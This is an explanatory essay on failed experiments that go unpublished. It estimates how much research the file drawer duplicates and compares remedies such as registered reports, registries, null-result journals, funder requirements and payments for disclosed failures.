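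"Double funding" sounds closest to repeated research. An American study had found suspicious overlaps among grants at a rate of about 0.03%, and PwC applied that rate to an estimated 189,014 public research grants in Europe. That gave about 50 overlaps, worth €89 million at the average size of an EU grant. In the American data, the first award in a pair was typically 1.9 times the size of the second, so PwC counted €31 million as the duplicated part. It then assumed that FAIR data would prevent 80% of this, which gives €24.6 million a year, less than a thousandth of the €26 billion.

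That sum is for double funding, where scientists accept money twice for the same project. Virginia Tech's *Double-dipping scientists may have received millions in duplicate funding* (2013) describes the American study, in which Harold Garner and colleagues looked for such cases by using software to compare 858,717 summaries of funded grants and contracts. According to Physics Today's *Duplication of grant funding may have reached $70 million*, they found 167 suspicious pairs, but only a third of the grants ran at the same time, so many of the others could have been legitimate renewals. Garner suspects that the software missed many cases and that the true share could be as high as 2.5% of research funding. But a scientist who is paid twice for one project knows how it went the first time, and may have done the work only once. PwC gave no figure for groups unknowingly repeating each other's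 failures.

### The 85%

Chalmers and Glasziou (2009), in *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*, estimated that correctable problems waste more than 85% of the money invested in medical research. Macleod (2014) used this figure to estimate that $200 billion was wasted in 2010 alone.

The 85% estimate comes from three successive losses of about half each. In *Is 85% of health research really "wasted"?*, Glasziou and Chalmers (2016) give the example of 100 projects, of which about 50 lead to a full publication. Of those 50, 25 have reports complete enough to use, and 12 or 13 of those also have no serious, avoidable design flaw. About 87.5% of the research is therefore wasted, which they had rounded down to 85%.

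Non-publication is only one of the three losses. If every project led to a publication and nothing else changed, 25 projects in 100 would pass instead of 12.5, and the waste would still be 75%. The unpublished half also includes successful projects. Most importantly, the calculation includes the money spent on unpublished studies but not the money spent repeating them. Glasziou and Chalmers mention the cost of doing further research without the missing results, but call it "incalculable".

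The estimate has other weaknesses as a figure for all medical research. It rests mainly on clinical trials, although more than two thirds of British government and charitable spending went on basic research. Glasziou and Chalmers think the problems are at least as bad in preclinical work. The estimate also assumes that unpublished studies have design flaws about as often as published ones.

Part of the 85% comes from repeating work that was already in print. Chalmers and Glasziou report that researchers designed more than half of new studies without referring to a systematic review of the existing evidence. In a survey they cite of researchers whose trials had later been added to such reviews, only 11 of the 24 respondents had known of the relevant review when they planned their trial. Publishing every failure would not stop this kind of repetition, so any estimate of the harm done by the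 file drawer would have to exclude it.

### Patents that became public sooner

A change in American patent law provides a better test of whether disclosure reduces duplication. The patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which in 2000 took about three and a half years on average, according to *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018). Applications filed on or after 29 November 2000 are published after 18 months unless the applicant opts out. The new rule shortened secrecy by about two years on average.

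*Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) measured duplication by counting how often patent examiners later cited each patent as the reason for blocking somebody else's claim. Examiners can block a claim when an earlier patent shows that the idea is not new or is obvious.

Suppose one firm applies to patent a valve the week before the rule changes, and another applies to patent a pump the week after. Firms working on similar valves may not learn of the valve application for three and a half years, while firms working on similar pumps can read the pump application after 18 months. If they read it and switch to other work, the pump patent should block fewer later claims than the valve patent.

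Lück and colleagues found this pattern. Their main comparison used 17,382 patents filed within a month of the change by inventors who sought protection only in the United States. Patents filed after the change blocked about 10% to 13% fewer claims at the American office and 5% to 10% fewer at the European one.

Lück and colleagues also tried two other comparisons:

- For inventions with both an American and a European patent, they compared how often each version blocked later European claims. After the change, the American version blocked about 7% fewer relative to its twin.
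- They compared inventions patented only in the United States with inventions also patented abroad, where publication after 18 months was already normal. The extra fall for the first group was between 3% and 4.5%. This probably understates the effect, because blocking also fell in the second group.

Across all methods, Lück and colleagues' estimates of the fall range from 2.9% to 14.3%, though the top figure seems to be a logarithmic coefficient that they did not convert. As a percentage it is 13.3%, which they also report. About 15% of the applicants who sought only American protection opted out of early publication. When Lück and colleagues matched these applicants' patents with similar ones from before the change, they found no significant difference, as one would expect if publication caused the fall.

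The result shows that some duplication depends on secrecy, but it is weak evidence about failed experiments, because people patent things that work. Unlike a null result, a competitor's patent also gives an inventor a legal reason to change course. It is also unclear how much research the rule prevented. Lawyers may have worded new claims to avoid patents that they could now read, after their clients had already done the work. More applicants gave up entirely before the change than after it, so careful wording probably doesn't explain the whole result. But Lück and colleagues saw no drop in research spending, which could mean that firms moved the money to new projects or that they carried on as before.

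Lück and colleagues call their own estimates of the savings speculative. If research carried on unchanged, the rule saved only the time that inventors, lawyers and examiners would have spent on patent claims that would have failed, which comes to millions of hours over nine years. If firms redirected 5% to 10% of their research to something new, the gain would be billions of dollars a year. They expect the true savings to be below this second estimate.

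The effect could be larger for failures because the patent rule made information public about two years earlier, whereas a failure in a file drawer may never become public.

### Researchers who say it happened

In the Springer Nature survey, 1,228 researchers said that a journal had accepted their most recent paper based on null results. Of these, 28% said that publishing it had prevented unnecessary duplication, according to *The benefits of sharing null results*, a chapter of the survey report. Authors can rarely tell whether this has happened. One Finnish engineer found out because someone got in touch to say they had cancelled a similar study after reading the paper. Other respondents may have been reporting what they hoped had happened.

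Of the 11,069 survey respondents, 13% (about 1,400 people) said they had at some point cancelled planned research to avoid repeating work that had given null results, and 27% had adapted their plans for the same reason. The respondents were self-selected, and the survey did not ask how much work the cancelled research would have involved, which may have ranged from an afternoon to a year.

These answers show that reported failures do prevent some repetition, but not how much repetition unreported failures cause, because nobody can remember being influenced by a null result they never heard about. Some researchers do find out, but too late. In the survey, an American medical researcher described losing more than two years to a widely used method that did not show what it was supposed to, and to antibodies that were close to useless. The warnings appeared only years later, as brief mentions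 in two articles about other things.

### 47 failures at Amgen

*Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012), a well-known paper, disclosed private failures from a decade of work at Amgen, a biotechnology company where Begley had run cancer research. Before Amgen committed to a line of research, its scientists tried to confirm the published findings behind it. They classed 53 of the papers they checked as landmarks, mostly because these described something completely new, such as a different way of attacking a tumour. They confirmed the findings of six of the 53.

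When Amgen's scientists could not reproduce a result, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials with them and repeat the experiment under their direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratory. Reason quotes Begley's account of a meeting with the lead scientist of one of the studies. Amgen had run the experiment 50 times without getting the published result. The scientist replied that his own team had run it six times, got the result once and published that one because it made the best story, which would mean that five failures went unpublished.

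Meanwhile, other researchers kept using the papers. In the most prestigious journals, papers that Amgen could not confirm had an average of 248 citations by May 2011, compared with 231 for those it could. In the next tier of journals, the averages were 169 and 13, though one paper with 1,909 citations accounts for much of that gap. Amgen confirmed very few papers in either tier. These averages imply that the 47 unconfirmed papers had over 9,000 citations in total. Begley and Ellis write that some had given rise to an entire field, with hundreds of later papers that extended the original claim without testing it. Some had also led to clinical trials in which patients took treatments that probably would not work.

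The article does not include an estimate of how many of those people would have stopped if Amgen had published its failures straight away. A citation can be a passing mention, and Begley and Ellis did not count the experiments behind the later papers. Most of those experiments also differed from Amgen's. Building on a false finding wastes money, but it does not repeat a failed test. Some groups presumably tried to reproduce the original result first, failed and moved on without publishing. These would be the true cases of wasteful duplication, but they would not appear in a citation count. Amgen's own tests do not qualify because they were deliberate replications.

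Begley and Ellis called findings "unconfirmed" if they were not robust enough to base a drug programme on, which does not mean they were false. Amgen also sometimes tested the findings in additional experimental models. A later project that openly repeated cancer experiments found a lower failure rate, though by different criteria. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that 54% of the original findings did not meet statistical standards the team had set in advance.

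The article did little to prevent further waste on these findings, because Begley and Ellis did not name the papers. According to Fox News' *In cancer science, many discoveries don't hold up*, some of the original authors had agreed to help only if Amgen's scientists signed a confidentiality agreement. Begley said "the world will never know" which 47 they were. A cancer researcher who read the article in 2012 learned to distrust famous papers in general but couldn't tell from it which experiment to cancel.

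### Several groups failing at the same thing

Begley and Ellis mention that the drug company Bayer had checked a set of published studies, 70% of them on cancer, and could validate only about a quarter well enough to continue its projects. They note that some of the papers might be the same ones Amgen had examined. If so, the two companies paid separately to discover the same thing, but outsiders can't check this without the names of the papers. Times Higher Education's *Amgen launches new platform to help fix scientific ‘reproducibility crisis’* reports that, according to the biochemist Bruce Alberts, drug companies had generally not made such attempts public.

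The comments in the Springer Nature survey include clearer cases, although they are anonymous and brief. A Swiss biologist published a paper on a type of experiment that had not worked, then learned that others had tried the same thing with the same result. A Canadian biologist discussed some null results informally with a journal and learned of other groups that had found much the same and had their papers rejected. The biologist and these groups then submitted three papers together. An American materials scientist said that one area of coal research survived only because of false positives, and that work in it more or less stopped after the scientist published a paper showing this.

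In the two biologists' cases, several groups had failed at the same thing and did not learn of each other until one of them tried to publish, so similar clusters probably exist where no group tried to publish. The survey can't show how common these are, because researchers who never learned of the other groups' failures could not have mentioned them.

### What has been measured

Researchers have measured how many null results go unreported in a few fields, and Lück and colleagues have measured what earlier publication does to competing patent claims. The amount of work that people repeat because of hidden failures is an inference. For a single hidden failure, it is

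later groups that try the same thing × share that would have found a report × share that would then have stopped

There is a little evidence about how many later groups would have found a report of the failure. Only 11 of 24 authors knew of the relevant review, which suggests that perhaps half of researchers find even what is easy to find. The survey answers show that some groups would have stopped if they had found a report. The number of other groups that try each failed idea matters most, but there are only anecdotes about it. Suppose that half of later groups would have found a report and half of those would have stopped. If four other groups try each failed idea, 100 hidden failures cause 100 needless experiments. If only one failed idea in ten is tried again, and by just one group, the same 100 failures cause two or three.

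## When is it reasonable not to publish a failure?

If nobody else would have tried an experiment, reporting its failure prevents no repetition, and somebody still has to write the report. The case for leaving some failures unpublished has three premises:

- Writing a report takes time, and so does reading one.
- Many failed experiments say little about whether the idea was right.
- People can read only so much, so journals should give them the findings that would change what they do.

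The argument for leaving some failures unpublished depends on the effort it takes to write and read about them. Nissen and colleagues point out that when information takes no effort to share or read, withholding it cannot improve decisions on average.

A failed experiment tells us little if it was weak or badly run. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) quotes a warning from 1975 that there are too many ways to get a null result, "including incompetence of the researcher". That is a reason to leave out uninformative experiments, whatever they found, but not well-run experiments with high power.

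### Findings that change a decision

The point about limited attention is harder to answer. In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) model it mathematically. A journal receives a study with an estimate and a standard error. If the journal publishes it, the public revises its beliefs and chooses the best policy given those beliefs. Otherwise, the public chooses the policy it would have chosen without the study. The model includes a penalty for publishing, which can represent the attention drawn away from other studies, so the journal should publish only if the expected gain from a better decision is larger than the penalty.

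One of their examples is a job training programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials expect the programme to lose $100 per trainee after costs, so they don't plan to run it. They are unsure enough to give a new study and their own expectation equal weight. If the study estimates a gain of $500, they now expect a gain of $200 and start the programme. If it estimates a loss of $300, they expect a loss of $200 and still don't run it. If publishing costs the equivalent of $50 per trainee, the journal should publish estimates of $200 or more and reject the rest.

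Now suppose the programme is already running because officials expect a gain of $100. The estimated loss of $300 makes them expect a loss of $100, so they close the programme. The estimated gain of $500 does not change their decision. Under this model, surprising results are more worth publishing than successful ones, so the result most worth publishing can be the failure of something people already do or believe in.

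The decision that matters for repeated research is whether to run an experiment. In the earlier example of five groups with the same idea, one null result from an experiment with 80% power made the others stop. By Frankel and Kasy's reasoning, that result deserves publication even if no official would ever act on it. When the experiments had 30% power, it took four null results to stop a group with a better test, and a journal that judged each result separately would have rejected all four.

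Frankel and Kasy address part of this problem in a second version of the model, in which more evidence arrives later and the public decides again. Publishing an unsurprising result then has some value, because it stops people from overreacting to a noisy later study. It has little value if the later evidence will be precise enough to settle the question, or so noisy that people will ignore it. In their numerical example, a result exactly in line with expectations is worth publishing only if its standard error is below about 28% of the standard deviation of people's initial beliefs.

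Selecting studies for their surprising results biases the published estimates, as does any rule that depends on what studies found. A journal can save readers' time without this bias by selecting on precision instead. Frankel and Kasy show that the best unbiased rule is to publish every study with a standard error below some cut-off. That rule would leave out weak tests and keep informative null results.

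They also say that publishing all results, or even all raw data, would be best if doing so had no downsides, and they suggest reading their model as advice for top journals, which get most of the attention. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Publishing the most valuable findings* (2022), Frankel urged reformers to be careful, because surprising studies could get buried under thousands that change nothing. Kasy's *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (2021) considers a system in which different outlets serve different purposes. A failed experiment in a searchable archive takes almost no attention from anyone except people planning something similar, who want to find it. Limited attention is therefore a much stronger reason to keep a failure out of a journal that people browse than out of an archive that they search.

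### Counting papers or counting experiments

De Winter and Happee (2013) argue in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* that leaving some results in the file drawer can make the published record more accurate. They simulated researchers who run the same experiment repeatedly, with 50 participants each time and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers published either every result or only those that differed significantly from the average of the results already in print, starting from an assumed effect of zero. After 40 papers, the published average was typically off by 0.017 under the selective policy and by 0.022 when researchers published everything. Researchers who published everything needed 68 papers to reach the accuracy that the selective policy reached in 40.

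The selective policy works in the simulation because later results correct the published average. If the average is too high, low results become easier to publish than high ones, and they bring it back down. Individual papers are unreliable because only extreme results are published, but their errors tend to cancel out.

Producing those 40 papers took an average of 704 experiments. Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues replied that the comparison should count experiments, which take time and money (*Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, 2014). They also simulated a case with no real effect, where researchers stop once the published results rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations or more.

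| | Publish everything | Publish only surprising results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real effect: papers needed for the same accuracy | 68 | 40 |
| Real effect: experiments needed | 68 | 704 |
| No effect: papers needed to rule it out | 4 | 8 |
| No effect: experiments needed | 4 | 114 |

When the effect is real, the selective policy takes 28 fewer papers but 636 more experiments. That is worthwhile only if writing and reading one paper takes more work than about 23 experiments. When there is no effect, the selective policy takes more papers as well as more experiments, so it doesn't save readers' time either. This is the case that matters for dead ends, and about 110 of its 114 experiments are repeats that a complete record would have made unnecessary.

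The two teams disagree about what is scarce. De Winter and Happee expect a research community to want only a fixed number of papers on any question, so they measure accuracy per paper. Van Assen and colleagues think time and money for experiments are scarce, and they trust meta-analysis, the statistical combination of many studies, to keep a large literature manageable. They add that someone who reads the 40 selected papers sees contradictory results and may waste more research looking for the causes of differences that are due to chance.

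In practice, De Winter and Happee disagree with van Assen and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. The selective policy depends on researchers comparing each new result with the published average. If they compare it with zero instead, which van Assen and colleagues think is usual, the simulated average settles near 0.4, above the true value of 0.3. De Winter and Happee accept that science probably does not correct itself this well in many fields, and write that "we do not encourage selective publication".

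### Failures that readers misinterpret

A better reason for caution is that a published failure can mislead. In the five-group example, after a null result from a test with 30% power, the next group should still run its own, better test, for an average net gain of 0.92. If that group wrongly assumes the failed test had 80% power, it gives up and loses that gain. A correctly read null result from a strong test saves the next group only 0.34, so by these numbers one misread failure cancels the benefit of nearly three informative ones.

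Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) reports on a PNAS paper by Jakub Tomek of Oxford, David Eisner of Manchester and others. They warn that researchers routinely make the mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Tomek said that claims that a drug has no effect kill further research. The article gives no example of a drug abandoned for this reason, so the warning is plausible but not a measurement. The article also says that about half of papers and conference presentations contain the mistake, but Oxford's announcement attributes that figure to other sources. The PNAS paper is mainly a guide to a better method.

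One reader of the article objected that trained scientists should judge the numbers for themselves, no matter how the authors phrase their conclusion. Tomek replied that people can check the claim fairly easily in the original paper, but it then spreads through papers that cite it.

The better method is *equivalence testing*, which starts from the assumption that there is an effect large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is none. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then calculates a range around the estimate, usually 1.645 standard errors on each side. The researcher can conclude that the effect is negligible only if the whole range lies within the chosen limits.

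Suppose a coin's bias matters only if it changes the chance of heads by at least five percentage points. After 53 heads in 100 tosses, the 90% confidence interval for the chance of heads runs from about 45% to 61%. That extends well past the 55% limit, so the question stays open. After 510 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval is 48.4% to 53.6%, which is within the limits of 45% and 55%, so the coin is fair enough.

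The conclusion depends on the limits. If a bias of three points mattered, even the thousand tosses could not rule it out. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, recommends asking independent experts to set the limits, so that researchers can't choose convenient ones. Koobs and Koning, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, doubt that researchers should reduce the question to a single limit. Researchers can also report the tightest limit that the data would pass, 3.6 points for the thousand tosses, and let readers decide whether that is tight enough.

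Fitzgerald applied equivalence tests to 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles published between 2020 and 2023 in the five leading economics journals. Depending on the method, the tests could not rule out an effect as large as the benchmark for 37% to 63% of the estimates behind these claims. The benchmarks, a fifth of a standard deviation and a correlation of 0.1, are lenient, since more than a quarter of the effects economists publish are smaller than a correlation of 0.1. Yet in a larger set of 279 such claims from article abstracts, 73% were made without any qualification about significance, size or lack of evidence.

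A study that fails an equivalence test can't exclude the effect, but it hasn't shown that the effect exists. Researchers seem to suspect that such failures are common. Fitzgerald asked 62 of them to predict the failure rate, and the median prediction was 35% to 38%, about three times the rate they considered acceptable. That distrust may explain part of the penalty for null results that Chopra and colleagues found. If so, researchers who show what their null result rules out may find it easier to publish. Showing this also makes readers less likely to give up a good idea because of a weak test.

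### When another attempt is worth making

Even a strong test, correctly read, can lead researchers to abandon a good idea. By convention, they accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect but only a 5% chance of a false positive. Fitzgerald traces this convention to the presumption that a false positive is four times as serious as a missed effect. Almudevar and Almudevar (2026), in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, argue on scientific and ethical grounds that researchers should weigh the two errors against each other instead of concentrating only on false positives.

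Suppose 30 out of 100 ideas are right and each idea is tested by one group with 80% power. The groups would miss six of the right ideas. Retesting every idea that failed would take about 73 more experiments and find about five of those six, or one for every 15 experiments. Retesting is worthwhile if finding a right idea is worth more than 15 times the cost of a test.

Errors in method strengthen the case for trying again. Suppose that one setup in four has a hidden fault that makes success impossible. The first groups then miss 12 correct ideas. If the second groups build their own equipment, they find about seven of these, one for every 11 experiments. If they borrow the first groups' equipment, faults included, they find fewer than four, one for every 22 experiments.

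In 1883, for example, the physicist Heinrich Hertz sent cathode rays between two charged metal plates, saw no deflection and took this as evidence that the rays were not charged particles. J. J. Thomson repeated the experiment in the 1890s and at first got the same result. He worked out that the rays were making the leftover gas in the tube conduct electricity, which cancelled the effect of the plates. With a better vacuum the rays bent, which helped Thomson identify the electron.

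Thomson knew about Hertz's failure, which let him look for the fault. A group that has never heard of a failure may well choose the same obvious setup and fail for the same reason. This case is therefore weak evidence that hiding failures helps by keeping later groups from being discouraged.

### What makes a failure worth reporting

Whether a report is worth writing depends mainly on the power of the test, how likely others are to try the same thing, and how much work it would take them. In the five-group example, an informative null result saves each group that stops about a third of the work of a test, or two months if the test takes six. A report that takes two weeks to write then saves as much time as it takes if it has about a one-in-four chance of stopping another group. If only half of later groups would find the report, and all of those would stop, the chance that another group will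 try the idea needs to be roughly even.

Two weeks spent writing a paper about a one-day experiment would be worthwhile only if the paper stopped about 30 groups from repeating it. Few one-day experiments would be repeated that often, so it is reasonable not to write the paper, though a short structured report could still be worth the few minutes it takes. It is also reasonable not to write a full paper about a weak test. Its result alone should not stop anyone from trying the experiment, but a short report would let others combine it with their own weak tests if it states how large an effect the test could not rule out.

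Researchers usually know what their experiment cost and can calculate its statistical power, but they have to guess how many others will try it. Several groups have probably already thought of an obvious next step from a famous paper. If an experiment needs an instrument that only a few teams can use, telling those teams about the failure may be enough.

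## Which remedies bring failed experiments into the open?

Most researchers who leave a failed experiment unpublished give up before submitting it to a journal, so making journals more willing to accept such experiments often doesn't help. The remedies with the best record intervene earlier or apply more pressure. Journals commit to publishing a study before its results exist, or funders withhold money until they receive the report.

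### Registered reports

A registered report goes to referees twice. At stage 1, before collecting data, the researchers submit their introduction, hypotheses and planned methods. The referees judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the experiment could answer it, and they can ask for a larger sample. If the plan passes, the journal gives *in-principle acceptance*, a promise to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. At stage 2, the researchers submit the finished paper and the referees check it against the plan.

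Registered reports deal directly with the fear of rejection, because the journal agrees to publish the paper before the results are known. They also help a little with lack of time, because much of the paper is written before the experiment starts and the researchers know that finishing it will not be wasted effort. A stage 1 referee may know of an earlier unpublished failure and can mention it before anyone spends money on a repeat. According to Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, in *Rewarding Failure*, over 300 journals offered the format by February 2024.

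In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the 71 registered reports they found in psychology, published by November 2018, with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Some of that gap may come from the questions studied rather than the format. Researchers choose which studies to submit as registered reports, and a team that distrusts a famous finding has a reason to get a promise of publication before checking it. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, and 39% of those had a positive result. But among the 30 on new questions, the figure was still only 50%.

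A rough calculation shows how much the choice of question could explain. Suppose that ordinary papers test ideas that are right 80% of the time, with 80% power and the usual 5% false-positive rate. If journals published everything, the share of positive results would be

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.65

If registered reports test riskier ideas that are right half the time, the share of positive results falls from 65% to about 43%, close to what Scheel and colleagues found. With these invented numbers, the choice of question explains 22 points of the gap. It cannot explain the other 31 points, between 65% and 96%. Even if every idea in the ordinary papers were right, tests with 80% power would succeed only 80% of the time.

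So something other than the choice of question raises the share of positive results in ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues suggest publication bias, an inflated rate of false positives, or both. Their comparison can't separate the two, which matters here because only publication bias puts studies in the file drawer, whereas a researcher who tries several analyses until one works still publishes something.

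Registered reports suit planned experiments with one main question, but they work much less well for a week of trying things out, since the researcher would have to wait for referees before starting. Researchers can also abandon a study after stage 1, and a count of published registered reports leaves those studies out.

### Registries and the RARE proposal

Preregistration lets anyone who checks the registry see who plans to test what, and by when, though no journal promises to publish the result. Researchers write the entry before they have a result, so someone who finds a three-year-old plan and no paper can't tell whether the experiment failed, never started or is waiting to be written up. But they at least know from the entry whom to ask.

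Most registries let researchers add results later, but few researchers do. *Reporting all results efficiently* (Laitin, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,845 projects in the American Economic Association's registry whose planned end date had passed. Researchers had marked 42% as complete and posted results for 11%. Results for the other 89% may be public elsewhere, since Leight and colleagues found public output for most field trials when they searched outside the registry. But someone who checks only the registry will usually learn just that a study was planned.

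Laitin and colleagues also read 30 of the entries that had results. Nearly all mentioned a null result, but they could link one to a registered hypothesis in only 17% of those that did.

Under the RARE proposal ("report all results efficiently"), researchers would post a short standard report in the registry covering every hypothesis they registered, whether or not they ever write a paper. They could use the form to explain a null result, such as by citing too small a sample, a problem with the procedure or a theory that is probably wrong. This explanation may be the most useful part of the report for someone deciding whether to try again. Each report would be citable and would appear in search engines, though researchers could keep it private for a while if a journal objected to earlier release.

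Few researchers fill in such forms unprompted, so RARE also involves the people who can prompt them. Ethics committees would approve a study only if it had a plan for reporting the results, on the grounds that volunteers believe they are contributing to knowledge. Funders would ask applicants whether they had posted all the results from their previous grants. Journals would check that authors had reported everything they registered, including anything left out of the paper.

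Writing these reports takes time, which is a particular problem for young researchers who need publications. Laitin and colleagues reply that people register only hypotheses they think important, so others will notice and cite the results even when they are null. That seems optimistic, because the economists surveyed by Chopra and colleagues rated a study as less important when its result was null. A stronger reply is that the original team can write the report faster than anyone else. If the team posted only the raw data, later researchers would have to learn how the data work before analysing them.

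Nobody has tried RARE in full. In the closest test, an experiment by Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, a blank form had no significant effect and a form already filled in by someone else had a small effect. Researchers will probably leave new registry fields blank unless a funder or journal requires them to be filled in.

### Journals for null results

Several journals have offered to publish failed experiments. Doctoral students in Mainz, Germany, founded the *Journal of Unsolved Questions* around 2010 to print null results alongside essays on open problems. Guerra and colleagues list others for ecology, biomedicine, pharmacy and machine learning, as well as the *Journal of Trial and Error*, which also accepts rejected grant applications.

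The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* closed in 2017 after 15 years because, according to its publisher, many other journals now accepted papers reporting negative results. That judgement seems premature, at least for neuroscience. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of 215 neuroscience journals by an American government institute. It found that 180 did not explicitly welcome null studies, and only 14 seemed to accept them without extra conditions, such as stronger evidence than a positive study would need.

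These journals address the fear of rejection but not the other reasons researchers leave failed experiments unpublished. Researchers still have to write a paper, and they get less credit for it because hiring committees tend to look at a journal's prestige. The journal's title also makes it obvious that the experiment failed. Readers have little reason to browse these journals, since a null result about bird song interests people who study birds, and they read journals about birds. The Springer Nature survey also found that most researchers don't know of a journal that encourages null results.

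Rewarding authors wherever they publish avoids some of these problems. In 2025 Trial & Error, the organisation behind the journal, opened its award for published failures to work from any venue. Ordinary journals can also publicly promise to judge null results fairly. Laitin and colleagues cite a study by Blanco-Perez and Brodeur, who found that leading health economics journals published significantly more null results after their editors jointly issued such a statement. A statement requires almost no resources, and it reaches authors who would never send a paper to a journal of failures.

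Shorter formats reduce the time it takes to write up a failed experiment. Some outlets accept a single experiment that isn't part of a larger story, and the preprint server bioRxiv has a section for contradictory results. But Curry and colleagues find that null results are still under-represented on such platforms, which suggests that removing peer review is not enough by itself to get researchers to write them up.

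### What funders and institutions could ask for

In May 2024, about 50 researchers, publishers, funders and others met to discuss publication bias. In an article that came out of the meeting, Curry and colleagues call earlier efforts "fragmentary and largely unsuccessful" and propose coordinated measures that would require action from all these groups.

| Who | What Curry and colleagues ask |
| --- | --- |
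| Funders | Make applicants report every outcome of earlier grants, including work they never started, and weigh this when awarding money |
| Universities | Hire and promote for sound methods, and let doctoral students graduate on null results |
| Established journals | Invite null studies openly and track how many arrive |
| Newer platforms | Offer free publication in simple formats |
| Scientific societies | Feature null studies at conferences and pay for their authors to travel |
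| Researchers | Publish their own null results and press for change |

The remedy in the first row is the most promising, because staying silent about failed experiments could count against researchers when they apply for their next grant. Curry and colleagues suggest a trial in which grant holders write one page on their null findings, which the referees of their next application can read. A page takes far less time to write than a paper. If it also covered abandoned work, it would record ideas that researchers dropped before they had a result, which hardly any other remedy does.

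They offer no test of these measures, but the British programme set a precedent for the first by holding back part of each grant until the full report appeared. Rules that are not enforced are less promising. American agencies can fine institutions that fail to report the results of certain clinical trials, but as of 2021 Laitin and colleagues knew of no institution that had paid such a fine.

### The American executive order

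On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), an order on the standards of government science. It lists nine qualities that science should have. The eighth is "accepting of negative results as positive outcomes", and the order contains nothing else on the subject. It requires agencies to revise their policies and report on their progress, but it does not require any scientist to publish a null result.

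The agencies' first answers relied heavily on what they were already doing. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) cites a policy, in force since fiscal year 2023, that expects researchers to share their data whether or not they publish, and a pilot that makes preprints (papers posted before peer review) easier to find. NIH also promised new initiatives once it had studied the replies to a 2024 public consultation. According to the American Institute of Physics, the National Science Foundation said that accepting null results would take "cultural change" and promised to work on shared norms.

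A year later, the health department that includes NIH reported a little more progress (HHS, 2026). It had revised its scientific integrity policy to support preregistration and the reporting of all results, including null ones. Its other examples are mostly older or would probably have happened anyway. They include the 2024 meeting that led to the article by Curry and colleagues, and a clinical trial which found that a faster test for choosing antibiotics did not help patients with bloodstream infections. Large clinical trials like that one are among the studies least likely to go unreported, because registration and reporting rules already cover many of them.

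The most concrete step came on 3 December 2026, when NIH announced that it would soon propose a policy under which all the researchers it supports share their results as preprints. Journals could then no longer keep a finished paper from readers. The policy's effect on the file drawer would depend on whether researchers must post every result or only the papers they choose to write. A rule that covered only finished papers would have missed most of the null results in the earlier TESS survey experiments, because researchers never wrote them up.

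Another part of the order could discourage disclosure. FABBS, a federation of American behavioural science societies, objects in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that the order lets a political appointee decide when findings need to be "corrected". The Federal Register text does put a senior appointee in charge of handling alleged violations, with the power to correct scientific information and refer staff for discipline. A government scientist may hesitate to publish a null result that embarrasses the agency.

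### Paying for failures

These remedies do little about companies that keep failures secret because the information is worth money. Guerra and colleagues, who work on law and economics, propose paying a firm for the value that information about its failure has to others.

Suppose exactly one of five compounds cures a disease, and the cure is worth $100 million. Three firms test one compound each, one firm after another. The first firm has a one in five chance of finding the cure. If it fails and tells nobody, the second firm also has a one in five chance, since it may pick the same useless compound. If the second firm hears about the failure, its chance rises to one in four, which is worth $5 million to it. The third firm gains as much from the same news. News of the failure is therefore worth $10 million to the other two firms and nothing to the first.

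Under the scheme, the first firm would receive that $10 million for publishing the details. If the second firm also failed, it would get about $8.3 million, because only one firm would be left to benefit. The industry or the government would pay.

In this model, a firm that fails leaves the race, so it loses nothing by disclosing the failure and even a small payment would persuade it to do so. (In Akcigit and Liu's scheme, the payment has to outweigh the advantage of hiding the failure from a rival.) Firms are paid the full amount to get them to start experimenting. If failures became public and earned nothing, each firm would do better to wait and let the others make the mistakes.

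Guerra and colleagues also consider "negative patents", which would let a firm own and sell the knowledge that an approach failed. Existing law makes this hard because a patent has to cover something that works, and a trade secret loses its protection once most of the industry knows it. Patent law can even discourage firms from publishing their failures, because courts are more willing to call an invention non-obvious, and so patentable, if others have tried and failed to make it. A firm that publishes its failure may therefore help a competitor get a patent.

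Paying for failure invites fraud. A firm could collect the $10 million by declaring a compound useless after a careless test, or no test at all. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to be worst early in the race, when the payments are largest. False reports could also mislead other firms. In the example, there is a one in five chance that the rejected compound is the one that works, and if so, the other firms would search the remaining four in vain. Inspecting the raw data would catch an invented experiment more easily than a careless one.

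Feldman (2022), in *Rewarding Failure with Patents*, objects more broadly to using the patent system to compensate companies for failures, because the more a firm fails, the more it receives. Guerra and colleagues partly avoid this by basing the payment on what the news is worth to others rather than on what the failure cost. But setting that payment requires knowing how many options remain, how many firms will try them and what success would be worth, which Guerra and colleagues concede a government would struggle to work out.

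### Ranking the remedies

The table puts the remedies in order of how good the evidence is that they bring failures into the open.

| Remedy | Main cause of silence it addresses | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered reports | Fear of rejection | Very large difference from ordinary papers, but researchers chose the format |
| Reminders with a filled-in form | Lack of time | Randomised experiment, small effect |
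| Joint statements by editors | Fear of rejection | More null results published afterwards, in one field |
| Holding back part of a grant | Lack of time | 98% of studies published, no comparison group |
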